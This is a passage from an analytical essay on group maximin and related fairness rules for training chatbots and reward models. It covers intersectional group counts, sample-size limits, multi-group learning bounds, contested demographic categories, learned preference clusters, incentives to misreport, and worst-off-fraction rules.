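This can matter when a developer lists only the groups that seem at risk. Suppose the list includes only women and people over 60, and the four combinations of sex and age are equal in size.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Younger men | 5 | 2 |
| Younger women | 5 | 2 |
| Older men | 5 | 2 |
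| Older women | 5 | 10 |
| Average, women | 5 | 6 |
| Average, over 60 | 5 | 6 |
| Average, everyone | 5 | 4 |

Group maximin picks Q, although three-quarters of users lose 3 points and the overall average falls. Older women raise the averages of both listed groups, and younger men belong to neither. Adding men to the list would reverse the choice, because they average 2 under Q. If the list includes all the groups for at least one attribute, those groups partition the population, so the lowest group average can't exceed the population average.

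A complete list still gives people unequal weights. If the old and southerners are equally sized groups that tie for last, and each gets half the weight, an old southerner counts twice as much as an old northerner, and a young northerner doesn't count at all. The extra weight depends on which groups people belong to, not on how well off they are. This could be defended because people in two disadvantaged groups often face two sets of obstacles, but under policy Q, older women get the extra weight even though they are the best-served people in the population.

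### From 25 groups to 1,920

Intersections avoid both gerrymandering on the listed attributes and double counting, but there are many of them. Suppose a developer records two sexes, five age bands, six regions, four levels of education and eight religions. This gives 2 + 5 + 6 + 4 + 8 = 25 single-attribute groups, but 2 × 5 × 6 × 4 × 8 = 1,920 intersections. A sixth attribute with three values would add three single-attribute groups and 3,840 intersections. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 subgroups in an example meant to reflect discrimination in Europe, before including age.

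Preference datasets are small by comparison. PRISM, a 2024 dataset that links people's judgements of chatbot answers to their demographics, covers 1,500 people. Even if they were spread as evenly as possible, 420 of the 1,920 combinations would be empty and the rest would have one person each. The eight religions would average about 188 people each. To get the 400 people per group that earlier gave a standard error of 0.1, a developer would need 3,200 people for the eight religions and 768,000 for the combinations, again with an even spread.

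With groups this small, the worst-off group may rank last mostly by chance. Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on 18 standard datasets and looked for the subgroup with the lowest accuracy. In two of the datasets, that subgroup had two members.

Kearns and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the data, so small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness for minorities. If the allowed unfairness is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the data has no protection, because even a model that is always wrong about its members would pass. The measure can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is right about 15% of a group's members and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its unfairness is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the model passes. If the developer collects more data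 until the group makes up 20%, its unfairness rises to 0.14, and the same model fails.

They suggest judging a model by the accuracy it very probably reaches for every group. For a group with measured accuracy $m$ and $n$ members in the data, their cautious figure is

$$m-1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

A measured accuracy of 90% becomes a cautious figure of 88% for a group of 1,000 and 74% for a group of ten. The model's score is the lowest cautious figure for any group, a rule that Himmelreich and colleagues compare to maximin. The rule gives a developer a reason to collect more data from small groups, because the figure usually rises as $n$ grows. It is less attractive for choosing between policies, since a small group can come last merely because the developer knows little about it. The formula also fails for very small groups. If the model is right about both members of a group of two,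 the cautious figure is 100%.

### A game between a learner and a regulator

Training for many overlapping groups is easier than measuring them. Diana and colleagues treat training as a repeated game between a learner, who chooses models, and a regulator, who decides how much each group's errors matter. The regulator first weights each group by its share of the population. In every round, the learner fits the model with the lowest weighted error, and the regulator then increases the weights of groups with large errors, much as Ramesh and colleagues' method does. The final predictor picks one of the models from all the rounds at random.

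Here the learner fits a new model every round, whereas Ramesh and colleagues adjust one language model a little at each step. Overlapping groups cause no difficulty, because the learner can convert group weights into individual weights with the formula from the double-counting example. Ordinary training software can then fit the model.

With $K$ groups, the worst group's error comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable after

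$$T=\frac{\ln K}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 16,100 rounds with 25 groups and 37,800 with 1,920. The list is 77 times as long, but training takes only 2.3 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the learner always finds the best model for the current weights. That is realistic for linear regression but not for most classifiers, and still less for language models.

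One test used arrest records from Broward County in Florida to predict who would reoffend within two years, with groups for both race and sex. The minimax model's error was about 32.5% for the worst group and as low as 29.5% for others. An algorithm that equalised errors gave every group a higher error, between 38% and 39%. Diana and colleagues also provide a version that minimises overall error while keeping every group's error within a limit the developer sets. When they limited each group's false positive rate to 5%, the overall error was 39%, and a limit of zero raised it to 44%.

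The number of groups hardly affects training time, but error estimates are less reliable for small groups. Diana and colleagues prove that the gap between a group's error on the training data and its true error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's sample size. The smallest group, which may have only one member when there are 1,920 combinations, therefore limits how far a developer can trust the minimum.

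### Guarantees for every group at once

Multi-group learning is a branch of theory about lists of groups that may be too long to write out. Its aim is a single predictor that does nearly as well on every group as the best model for that group, even when groups overlap. If $P(g)$ is group $g$'s share of the population, the requirement is

$$P(g)\times\big(\text{predictor's error on } g-\text{best model's error on } g\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } g.$$

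The difference in brackets is regret, with prediction errors in place of utilities. A predictor can meet this requirement for all groups at once because it takes each person's attributes as input, and the best prediction for an older woman is the same whether we group her by age or by sex. A policy that must treat everyone alike cannot adapt to those attributes, so it may fail the requirement for some groups. In the example of the friendly and curt responses, group F could get 10 and group C could get 8, but no single policy comes close to both. The theory therefore applies more directly to reward models, which predict people's choices, than to the chatbot's own behaviour.

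How much data this takes was an open question for learners that can't check every group and model one by one. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed is proportional to

$$\frac{d_G+d_H}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and that in general no method can do better. Here $d_H$ measures how flexible the class of models is, and $d_G$ how varied the groups are. Both are VC dimensions: the largest number of examples that the class can divide into two sets in every possible way. For a list of $K$ groups, $d_G$ is at most $\log_2 K$, so doubling the list adds at most 1.

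With five attributes, we can form a group by fixing the values of any of them and leaving the others open, as in "women", "women over 60" or "everyone". The attributes in the example above give 3 × 6 × 7 × 5 × 9 = 5,670 such groups, but each person belongs to only $2^5 = 32$ of them. Okoroafor shows that $\log 32$ can then replace $d_G$, so the thousands of groups add very little to the data needed.

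However, the guarantee multiplies each group's regret by the group's share. For a group with one 1,920th of the population, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows a regret of 19 in a setting where the largest possible error is 1, which is no guarantee at all. To keep regret below $\varepsilon$ inside every group with a share of at least $\gamma$, Okoroafor's method for intersections needs a number of examples proportional to

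$$\frac{d_H+\log k}{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of groups each person belongs to. With $\gamma = 1/1{,}920$, that is 1,920 times as many as for the population as a whole. A developer who trained a separate model on the smallest group alone would need data at the same rate. So a long list costs little in itself, but a list with tiny groups is expensive.

*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee, which holds with high probability for each group separately but not for all groups together. That is enough if only one group will matter and nobody knows which. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) gives a faster rate, but it similarly requires that the choice of group not depend on the data, and also that each group have a model that makes no errors on it. Group maximin compares every group,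 so all the estimates must be accurate at once. If each of 1,920 estimates has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, about 96 of them will be, and the lowest estimate is likely to be among those.

*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that the error of any method covering all groups together must grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, even when there are only two models to choose from. In the proof, people have many yes-or-no attributes, and the learner doesn't know which one matters. The more attributes there are, the more likely it is that an irrelevant one looks important by chance. Going from 25 groups to 1,920 makes this part of the error about 50% larger.

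Multicalibration is a related guarantee about probabilities. Suppose a reward model predicts, for various users and pairs of responses, a 70% chance that the user prefers the plainer response. Multicalibration requires that about 70% of those predictions come true among women, among people over 60, and in every other group on the list. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that multicalibration takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples if the list may grow as the target error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for calibration over the whole population. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four times. The amount of data again grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

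A multicalibrated reward model would give a developer better evidence about intersections, but it wouldn't make any group better off. It also wouldn't determine the missing constant in each group's rewards, because multicalibration concerns only the probabilities of choices.

### Where to stop

A developer who lists 1,920 combinations can always add another attribute, such as disability or first language. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that this creates a dilemma for the usual approach to intersectional fairness. Developers can keep splitting groups without end, or they can stop at some list, and people in the omitted combinations may then suffer the gerrymandering that intersections were meant to prevent. *Unfairness in AI* (Blog of the APA, 2022) describes the same dilemma as a question about how many attributes and subgroups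 to consider.

Facebook's hate speech rules, as ProPublica reported them in 2017, show how the choice of listed attributes affects which groups are protected. Kearns and colleagues explain that the company protected any group defined by a combination of listed attributes. Black women and white men were both protected because race and sex were on the list, but black children were not protected because the list didn't include age.

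One reply to Kong is that the splitting does end. A million people can be split into at most a million groups, and once each person is alone in a group, group maximin has become individual maximin. Someone who thinks only individuals matter could accept this. But it abandons the group rule, and it makes performance impossible to measure reliably because, as Himmelreich and colleagues note, a classifier's accuracy on a single prediction is either 0 or 1.

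Kearns and colleagues offer a statistical reason to stop earlier. If groups can be defined after seeing the results, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Critics can likewise object to any policy by pointing to the group of people it serves worst. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that can be defined from the protected attributes by a class of rules whose VC dimension is small relative to the amount of data. This prevents critics from inventing a group to fit the results, but it doesn't determine which attributes a developer should protect. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticises limits of this kind as arbitrary, warns that they may repeat the gerrymandering they are meant to solve, and recommends involving more of the people affected.

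Lyon's causal test, which counts a group if membership helps cause its members' disadvantage, addresses the choice of attributes better. In the four-policy example, it includes the combinations of age and region. Splitting them again by eye colour would add nothing unless eye colour also affected how the model treats people. Most possible splits fail this test, so the list of groups stays finite for a reason unrelated to computing power. But developers rarely know the causes in advance. They can search for badly served combinations, as the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues does, and then check the results on new data, because the worst of thousands of groups will often look bad by chance.

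The causal test and the statistical limit can conflict. Himmelreich and colleagues mention Hungarian Roma, who face discrimination in the housing market and are a small group within a small nationality. If a housing chatbot serves them badly for reasons related to that discrimination, they pass Lyon's test, but a dataset may include only a handful of them. If they were removed from the list, their treatment would no longer count, but keeping them could let a few people's answers decide the policy for everyone. A developer therefore has good reason to collect more data from that group first, and to publish its average with the margin of error in the meantime.

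## When group boundaries are contested

Collecting more data from Hungarian Roma requires a way to identify who is Roma. A person may tick one box on a census form, give a researcher a different answer, and have neighbours who disagree with both. Before applying group maximin, a developer has to decide which attributes to include, how to divide each attribute into groups, who belongs to each group, and who has the authority to make these decisions. People often argue about all four questions at once, but a good answer to one may not settle the others.

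### Four disputes

Human rights treaties show how hard it is to settle which attributes count. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, religion, political opinion, property and birth. Its list and that of the European Convention on Human Rights both end with "other status" (both quoted in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*). Neither names age, disability or sexual orientation, so somebody has to decide whether "other status" covers them. Foran (2022), in *Grounding unlawful discrimination*, proposes a test for new grounds. The characteristic must be morally irrelevant in general and socially salient, meaning that attitudes which rank people as unequal commonly attach to it.

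Political opinion is a hard case for a chatbot. The Covenant protects it, but a group that shares an opinion may be dissatisfied because accurate answers contradict its members' beliefs. If a developer measures utility by people's choices, raising that group's utility could mean making the answers less accurate.

Even when everyone agrees to include race among the groupings, the choice of racial categories can change a measured gap. Until 1997, US federal statistics had a single category for Asians and Pacific Islanders. Native Hawaiians objected that they made up about 3% of it, so their circumstances hardly affected its averages. The government then split the category. In the 2000 census, 44% of Asian adults over 25 had a bachelor's degree, compared with 14% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders and 24% of the whole population. The figure for the combined category would have been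 about 43%. The split alone moved Pacific Islanders from a group well above the national figure to one well below it.

Disputes about who belongs to a group can also distort the measured gap between groups. In the United States, people usually state their own race on census forms, but a funeral director records it on the death certificate, sometimes by guessing. Arias, Heron and Hakes (2016), in *The Validity of Race and Hispanic-origin Reporting on Death Certificates in the United States*, put misclassification at 40% for American Indians and Alaska Natives and 3% for Hispanic people. When a certificate lists an American Indian as white, the death is missing from the American Indian total even though the person was included in the group's population count, so the group's death rate looks lower than it is.

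A developer who guesses group membership from users' writing would run into the same problem. Suppose a group's real members average 4 and everyone else averages 8. If only 60% of the people the software assigns to the group belong to it, the group's measured average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6. If another group averages 5, group maximin will prioritize it, even though the first group is worse off.

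The best record of group membership depends on how the harm arises, so it is not always self-description. If a model gives worse answers to people with Arabic names, it harms everyone with such a name, including Christians. If it gives bad advice about fasting during Ramadan, it harms people who fast, whatever their names.

Someone also has to make the final decision about which groups to recognize and who belongs to them. For decades, the US government counted people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white on federal forms. Many of them asked for their own category, and in March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the categories for federal agencies, created one. In France, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity could not classify people by ethnic origin or race. Under apartheid, the South African government had the final say over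 people's racial classification. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Private Discrimination*, mentions people who grew up thinking of themselves as white until surprising facts about their ancestry led the authorities to treat them as coloured.

AI developers may never notice that they are making this decision, because the data already comes divided into categories. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, compared countries because the survey they used recorded countries.

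### Following the lines of disadvantage

One position is that a developer should define groups by the social divisions along which disadvantage already exists. The philosopher Charles Mills argued for including race, objecting to Rawls's decision to leave it out of his main theory.

Mills, in *Theorizing Racial Justice*, concludes that Rawls's theory does not apply to the United States at all. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls excludes caste, slave and racist states from what he means by a democratic society. Mills argues that the United States is a racist society, meaning that race has deeply shaped its main institutions, not merely that many of its people hold racist views. His evidence includes slavery, legal segregation, and present-day gaps in wealth and barriers to voting. If he is right, even Rawls's exception for race and sex helps little, because Rawls meant it for societies that are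 already nearly just.

T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher who knew Rawls well, told Mills in 2019 that Rawls had thought of the United States as a racist society. Mills replied that it would be strange to devise a theory that excluded one's own country, and that Rawls had called the still-segregated America of 1945 a liberal democratic people. Mills's reading relies heavily on one sentence in a late book. But he also makes a weaker complaint that doesn't depend on that sentence. He says that neither Rawls nor his followers worked out what justice requires in correcting racial injustice.

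In Mills's version of the veil of ignorance, people know that one race has dominated the others, but not which race they belong to or how large each race is. Without knowing those proportions, they cannot maximise expected utility as Harsanyi's choosers do. Mills thinks they would choose three principles of equal priority: ending racially unequal citizenship, ending racial exploitation and ending racial disrespect.

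This supports a developer who lists races as groups, and perhaps one who ignores their sizes, but it gives much less support to taking the minimum. Mills leaves out the difference principle because he thinks racial justice requires closing the gap between races. Group maximin allows that gap to widen as long as the worst-off race gains.

Mills's argument also does not determine exactly where to draw group boundaries. His veil distinguishes a dominant race from everyone else, but he acknowledges that "nonwhite" combines groups with different histories and claims. For instance, Native Americans have demanded land and sovereignty, while African Americans have demanded affirmative action or reparations. An average across all nonwhite groups would therefore not describe any one of them well.

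Under Lippert-Rasmussen's more general criterion, a group is socially salient if people's belief that someone belongs to it affects how they deal with that person in many areas of life. Sex, race and religion meet this criterion almost everywhere, but having green eyes does not. Salience is a matter of degree, since membership can matter slightly or overwhelmingly, and in few situations or many.

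For group maximin, listing every salient group is safer than listing only disadvantaged ones, because the rule gives unlisted groups no protection of their own. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* explains that salience is symmetrical, so men count as well as women, while a test of group disadvantage admits only groups that are badly off. As part of a definition of discrimination, a test of disadvantage may also admit too many groups. The encyclopedia's example is low intelligence, which is associated with poverty, though it seems odd to call a university discriminatory for considering intelligence in admissions. This objection is weak for group maximin, because a chatbot can badly serve people who find long explanations hard to follow, and a developer has good reason to check whether it does.

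The main difficulty for this position is that salience may not matter morally in itself, as Lippert-Rasmussen concedes. He compares prejudice against a racial minority with an equally strong but eccentric prejudice against anyone with an ancestor from Inverness. If the victims suffer the same harm, it is hard to see why the first is worse. His definition of discrimination also covers refusing to hire a woman because of her sex, but not because of her freckles. Hellman (2014), reviewing his later book *Born Free and Equal?*, doubts that anyone can draw this line without first having a theory of what makes discrimination wrong.

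Lippert-Rasmussen's best reply is that eccentric prejudices usually do little damage. A green-eyed applicant whom one employer rejects can apply to another, and will probably conclude that the first was an oddball. Members of salient groups face the same treatment repeatedly, so the harms add up.

This reply is less convincing for a language model with hundreds of millions of users. If the model gives worse answers to people who write without punctuation, it does so every time they use it, and other companies' models may have the same fault because they were trained on similar text. These people are not a socially recognized group, so nobody would have thought to list them. Salience is a good guide to where a developer should look first, but a model can also create new disadvantages for groups that are not salient.

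### Categories that an objective can harden

A second position starts from the fact that people made these categories and keep remaking them. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, criticise researchers for treating race as a fixed property of a person, like height, when it is the product of institutions and history. They point out that "race" can mean, among other things, how people identify themselves, how others see them or what they look like, and that these may not agree. They recommend that researchers choose the meaning that fits their question and consider how the categories came about.

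Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, make a deeper objection. Many methods for detecting unfairness treat sex as a cause separate from its effects, and estimate what would have happened to a woman if she had been a man and everything else had stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that much of what these methods hold fixed is part of what being a woman means in a particular society, so we can't remove the category and leave the rest in place.

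Hu has since raised a related problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a case of sexual harassment. A man fires a female employee for rejecting his advances. To test whether he fired her because of her sex, we imagine that she had been a man. If we assume that the employer would still have been attracted to the employee, he would still have fired them, and sex appears to make no difference. If we assume instead that he is attracted only to women, the firing depended on her sex. To choose between these assumptions, we must already have decided whether unwanted attraction counts as treatment because of sex.

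The same problem affects Lyon's proposal to list a group when membership helps cause its members' disadvantage. Suppose a chatbot gives poor answers about pregnancy. A man who asks the same question gets the same poor answer, so if we hold the question fixed, sex has no effect. If we let the questions vary as they do in life, women get worse answers on average. We can't decide from the data which comparison to make. The natural view that women have a complaint here is a judgement about what being a woman involves, and somebody has to defend it.

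Group maximin can also reinforce a category by making its members seem more alike than they are. Suppose 60% of Hindu users prefer formal answers, and a developer trains a language model that is given each user's religion. The reward model for Hindus scores formal answers higher, so the language model gives formal answers to nearly all of them. When the developer collects new choices, Hindu users are choosing mostly among formal answers. As Wu and Bodhwani note, people can't select a viewpoint that never appears among the candidates. The new data will then seem to confirm that Hindus prefer formal answers.

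Someone who accepts these points can still want to record people's race. Money is also a social construction, and lacking it still affects people's lives. If a society has treated people differently by race, a developer who refuses to record race cannot find out whether a model does the same. Wu and Bodhwani suggest using demographic labels to define and check a population, without assuming that each group has one characteristic opinion. They also suggest testing a model on questions that groups answer alike, since a model that produces different answers there is adding a stereotype.

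That is a good defence of auditing by group, but a weaker one of group maximin, which feeds the group averages back into training. The risk of hardening is greatest when the model can see a user's group and adapt to it, and smaller when everybody gets the same policy.

### How well demographic groups predict preferences

Both positions so far assume that demographic groups tell us something about what people want. Researchers usually measure this by the share of variation that group membership explains,

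$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2}{\text{total variance}},$$

where $\bar y_g$ is the average answer in group $g$, $\bar y$ is the overall average, and $n_g/n$ is the group's share of people. The result is 0 if all groups have the same average and 1 if everyone agrees with the rest of their group.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined datasets in which people rated subjective qualities of text, such as offensiveness. Demographic, social and behavioural facts about the raters together explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings. Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between the texts, so these facts may explain a larger share of the disagreement between people about the same text.

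Prediction experiments support the same conclusion. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) added components for demographic groups to a model that predicted how individuals would rate toxic comments, and found no significant improvement. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen et al., 2025) found that examples of a person's earlier answers predicted later ones better than demographics did.

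Groups can differ even when group membership explains only a small share of the variation in answers. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 judgements from 1,484 people and found that raters' backgrounds had significant effects. If membership in one of two equally large groups explains 10% of the variation, the group averages differ by $2\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.63$ standard deviations, a substantial gap. But if we pick one person at random from each group, and answers are normally distributed, the person from the higher group has the higher answer only 68% of the time. The other 90% of the variation is within the groups, and group maximin ignores it.

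Choices between chatbot answers may also understate how much groups differ. If the answers are all polite, moderate and about the same length, people who want something else have no way to show it.

### The hardest group to serve

The attribute used to define the groups matters, as does the size of the gaps. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* with answers to two US opinion surveys, one from 2017 on gender and health and one from 2021 on the economy and democracy. They divided respondents in nine ways: by ideology, party, education, religion, income, age, race, region and sex.

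They asked whether a market of different language models could serve everybody, even if no single model did. For each group, they treated the share of members who gave an answer as that answer's utility. They then looked for the weighted combination of several models' answers that came closest to those utilities, and measured the remaining error on questions they had held back.

The group with the largest error depended on the partition and sometimes on the survey:

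| Partition | Hardest group to fit |
| --- | --- |
| Ideology | Very conservative people, in both surveys |
| Religion | Protestants in 2017, agnostics in 2021 |
| Income | People earning $100,000 or more, in 2021 |

In each partition, the hardest group's error was 5 to 20% above the average. If the average error were 0.10, the hardest group's would be between 0.105 and 0.12. With differences this small, chance may contribute to a change in the groups' order, along with the change of topic.

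If a developer used this error to measure disadvantage, group maximin would give priority to Protestants on one set of questions and agnostics on another, or to the richest people in the sample. This is partly because the error measures how well a mixture of models reproduces a group's opinions, not how well a chatbot serves its members. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a partition chosen once, using one set of questions, identifies the worst-off group.

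### Letting the data find the groups

If demographic labels predict preferences poorly, developers could instead group people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does. They then don't have to ask about religion or decide who counts as Asian, and they can discover divisions that surveys don't ask about. Members of a learned group also want similar things, so the group's average describes them better. Lippert-Rasmussen's concession also supports this approach, because if salience has no moral weight of its own, a badly served cluster with no name has as good a claim as a badly served religious group.

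However, the clusters depend on what the developer asks. Suppose equal numbers of users want answers that are short and warm, short and curt, long and warm, or long and curt. Each user makes ten choices between responses and follows their taste 90% of the time. The table shows the average prediction loss per person, where lower is better.

| Questions asked | One cluster | Two, split by length | Two, split by tone | Four clusters |
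| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 on length, 2 on tone | 6.93 | 3.99 | 6.20 | 3.25 |
| 2 on length, 8 on tone | 6.93 | 6.20 | 3.99 | 3.25 |

With two clusters, the best division of the same users depends on which subject the developer asked about more often. If the algorithm splits users by the length they prefer, half of each cluster likes warmth and half likes curtness, so the disagreement about tone disappears from both averages.

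The data don't determine the number of clusters either. More clusters always fit the training data at least as well, up to one for each person. A developer can test the clusters on new choices and stop adding more when predictions no longer improve, but the number that predicts best may still leave a small group, such as blind users, inside a larger one with mostly similar tastes. Splitting them off would hardly improve the predictions, however badly the model serves them.

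Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether clusters reappear when the developer resamples the data, whether they still predict answers to new questions, and whether they add anything beyond simple descriptors or a few earlier answers. They also recommend that a developer who gives a cluster a name, such as "traditionalists", confirm the interpretation with people.

Passing these tests would still leave a political problem. Lippert-Rasmussen observes that we more readily see discrimination when each person belongs to one group, the groups are clearly distinct and membership is evident. His example of a grouping that meets none of these conditions is "people of a similar outlook", which almost exactly describes a preference cluster. Its members don't know they belong to it, so they can't meet, choose a representative or object that the developer has misunderstood them, as Native Hawaiians did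 about their category.

A defender of clusters can answer that members of a demographic group rarely all agree either, and that a developer could tell people which cluster they are in and ask whether the description fits. That would help, but an interest group takes years to form, and a cluster may have changed by the next round of training. Clusters are more useful for finding badly served people than for deciding whose complaints count.

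### What people gain from moving a line

Under group maximin, the worst-off group can have far more influence than its size would suggest, so people have a reason to care how the developer defines the groups. The Tigrinya speakers counted under "other" had no influence on the policy. If they persuaded the developer to list them separately, they would become the worst-off group, and training would focus on improving results for them. Their request would be honest and could be entirely fair.

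Well-served people have the opposite incentive. Someone who gets 7 in a worst-off group that averages 5 benefits from staying in it, because a gain to that person raises the minimum group average as much as an equal gain to a member who gets 3.

People can also gain by understating how satisfied they are. In the example of the friendly and curt responses, group F values them at 10 and 0, group C values them at 2 and 8, and the model gives each response half the time. Suppose members of C report 0 and 6 instead. The developer now sets $10p = 6(1-p)$, so the friendly response appears with probability $p = 0.375$. By their real values, members of C get 5.75 instead of 5, and members of F get 3.75. If F also lowers its reports by 2, $p$ returns to one half and both groups get 5 again, but the ratings no longer measure how well off anyone is.

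Asking for choices instead of ratings does not remove the incentive. In the earlier example of two groups that want opposite responses, the more united group got its favourite only 16% of the time when the developer measured reward from each group's less popular response. If its members answered carelessly and chose their favourite only 60% of the time, as the other group did, they would get it half the time. Under a regret rule, they would instead gain by exaggerating their agreement.

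A few hundred coordinated accounts could manipulate learned clusters by answering alike and forming a cluster of their own. If these accounts supply 1% of the choices, they have roughly 1% of the influence on a pooled reward model. Under maximin, they could direct most of the training if their cluster has the lowest reward.

These incentives arise because everybody shares one policy. Collina and colleagues consider a system that asks users their type and gives each type the policy that is best for it. They prove that users gain nothing by lying, since claiming another type would only get them a policy designed for someone else. A developer who can personalise in this way avoids much of the problem, except where one person's answer affects others.

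Developers also have an incentive to choose the group boundaries that make their results look best. A company could divide people into groups in nine ways, calculate the lowest group average for each, and publish only the highest of the nine. It could do this without falsifying any number, for example by reporting results by sex when the real differences are between religious groups.

### Safeguards

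The simplest way to prevent a developer from choosing groups that make its results look good is to fix the groups before measuring anything. The developer can publish the list of groups, the reasons for each attribute, the source of membership data and the measure of utility before calculating the averages.

A fixed list of groups excludes people nobody thought of. The treaties' solution is worth copying. They list named grounds, followed by an open category and a procedure for adding to the list. Foran's test could be part of that procedure, with an additional route for groups that the model itself serves badly, such as people who write without punctuation. The developer would add new groups at the next round of training, after confirming the disadvantage on fresh data. Mills describes racial justice as a way of moving from a deeply unjust society towards a better one, which suggests reviewing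 old entries as well.

Publishing results under several partitions shows how much the choice of partition matters. For each one, a developer can report every group's average, size and margin of error, along with the policy that group maximin would pick. If self-described race, perceived race, religion and learned clusters all lead to the same policy, the argument over categories need not delay the decision. Otherwise, readers can see which boundary changes the result and argue about that one. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend comparing coarse and fine groups on the same questions, so that differences between questions aren't mistaken for differences between people.

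To limit false reports, a developer can rely partly on measures that users cannot lower at will, such as the rate of factual errors in answers to each group. Checking whether people belong to the groups they name would be more intrusive and can lead to abuses like those of apartheid officials, who classified people by race. It is usually better to accept how people describe themselves and watch for sudden changes, such as hundreds of new accounts that claim the same identity and give the same answers.

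None of this settles who should define the groups. A company has an interest in the result, and so does every group on the list. An outside body could set the categories after hearing from the people it proposes to classify, as the Office of Management and Budget does for US agencies. Native Hawaiians asked that office to include them in the American Indian category, but tribal governments objected, and the office created a new category instead. Native Hawaiians still knew whom to ask, the office published its reasons, and anyone could use the new category to see how they were doing.

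## Rules that depend less on the list of groups

Arguments over categories matter less if the developer uses a rule whose choice changes little when somebody redraws the groups. The four-policy example is a useful test because group maximin picked a different policy for each of the four lists of groups. Here are the utilities again, with each kind of user making up a quarter of the population.

| Policy | Young, north | Young, south | Old, north | Old, south | Average |
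| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

A and B contain the same four utilities, assigned to different people. A rule that depends only on how many people get each utility must rank A and B equally, whether users are grouped by age or by region. It also can't treat a gap between regions as worse than a gap between age groups. Anyone who agrees with Young that some gaps between social groups are a special injustice will still want group labels.

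### The worst-off fraction

The developer can pick a fraction $q$, such as 10%, and score each policy by the average utility of the worst-off $q$ of people, whoever they are. With $n$ people, the score is

$$W_q(\pi)=\min_{|S|=qn}\ \frac{1}{qn}\sum_{i\in S}u_i(\pi),$$

where $S$ runs over every possible set of $qn$ people. Financial analysts call the same calculation, applied to losses, conditional value at risk. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon with reading it as a fairness measure: the worst average loss of any subgroup of a given size. On that reading, the rule is group maximin with every group of that size on the list.

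In the four-policy example, the worst-off half average 3 under A and B, 4 under C and 1 under D. C wins for any fraction below 60%, A and B tie for first above 60%, and D never wins. At 100%, the rule becomes the average rule.

The choice of fraction can matter as much as the list of groups did. For the ten chatbot users, the worst-off 10% is one person, who gets 2 under Brisk and 1 under Plain, so the rule picks Brisk. The worst-off 20% average 3 under Brisk and 4 under Plain, so the rule picks Plain. At 30% the policies tie at 5, and from 40% upwards the rule picks Brisk again.

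The developer gains a guarantee for groups that nobody has listed. If a group makes up at least a fraction $q$ of the population, its average can't be below $W_q$, because $W_q$ is the lowest average that any set of that size can have. The guarantee may be loose. Under A, for example, $W_{1/2}$ is 3, although both age groups average 6.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) used a closely related rule to train models in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their motivating example is a speech recogniser that fails on minority accents, and whose developer does not know who has which accent or how many accents there are. Their method finds the reweighting of the training examples, within a set distance of the original data, that gives the highest average loss, and trains the model to reduce that loss. One possible reweighting puts all the weight on one group's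 members. If that group supplies a share $a$ of the data, a distance of $(1/a-1)^2$ is always enough to include that reweighting, so the developer needs only a lower limit on the size of the groups to protect.

That distance is 16 for a group with a fifth of the data and 9,801 for a group with 1%. At 9,801, the method guards against a very wide range of reweightings, most of which match no group anyone cares about. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their guarantee is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them.

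They also had a practical reason to protect minorities. Users who get bad results tend to leave, so the next model has less data on people like them and serves them even worse. In one simulation, two groups of 1,000 users were equally well served at first. Chance made one group slightly smaller, and training on the average loss then favoured the larger one. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from the smaller group remained. Their method prevented this kind of decline in examples where ordinary training failed, and it raised minority users' satisfaction in a text-autocomplete test with online workers.

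A rule that selects the worst results will also select bad data. Suppose 2% of accounts are bots that answer at random, and the developer protects the worst-off 5% of accounts. No policy can satisfy random answers, so under every policy the bots may fill two-fifths of the protected fraction and displace real people who belong in it.

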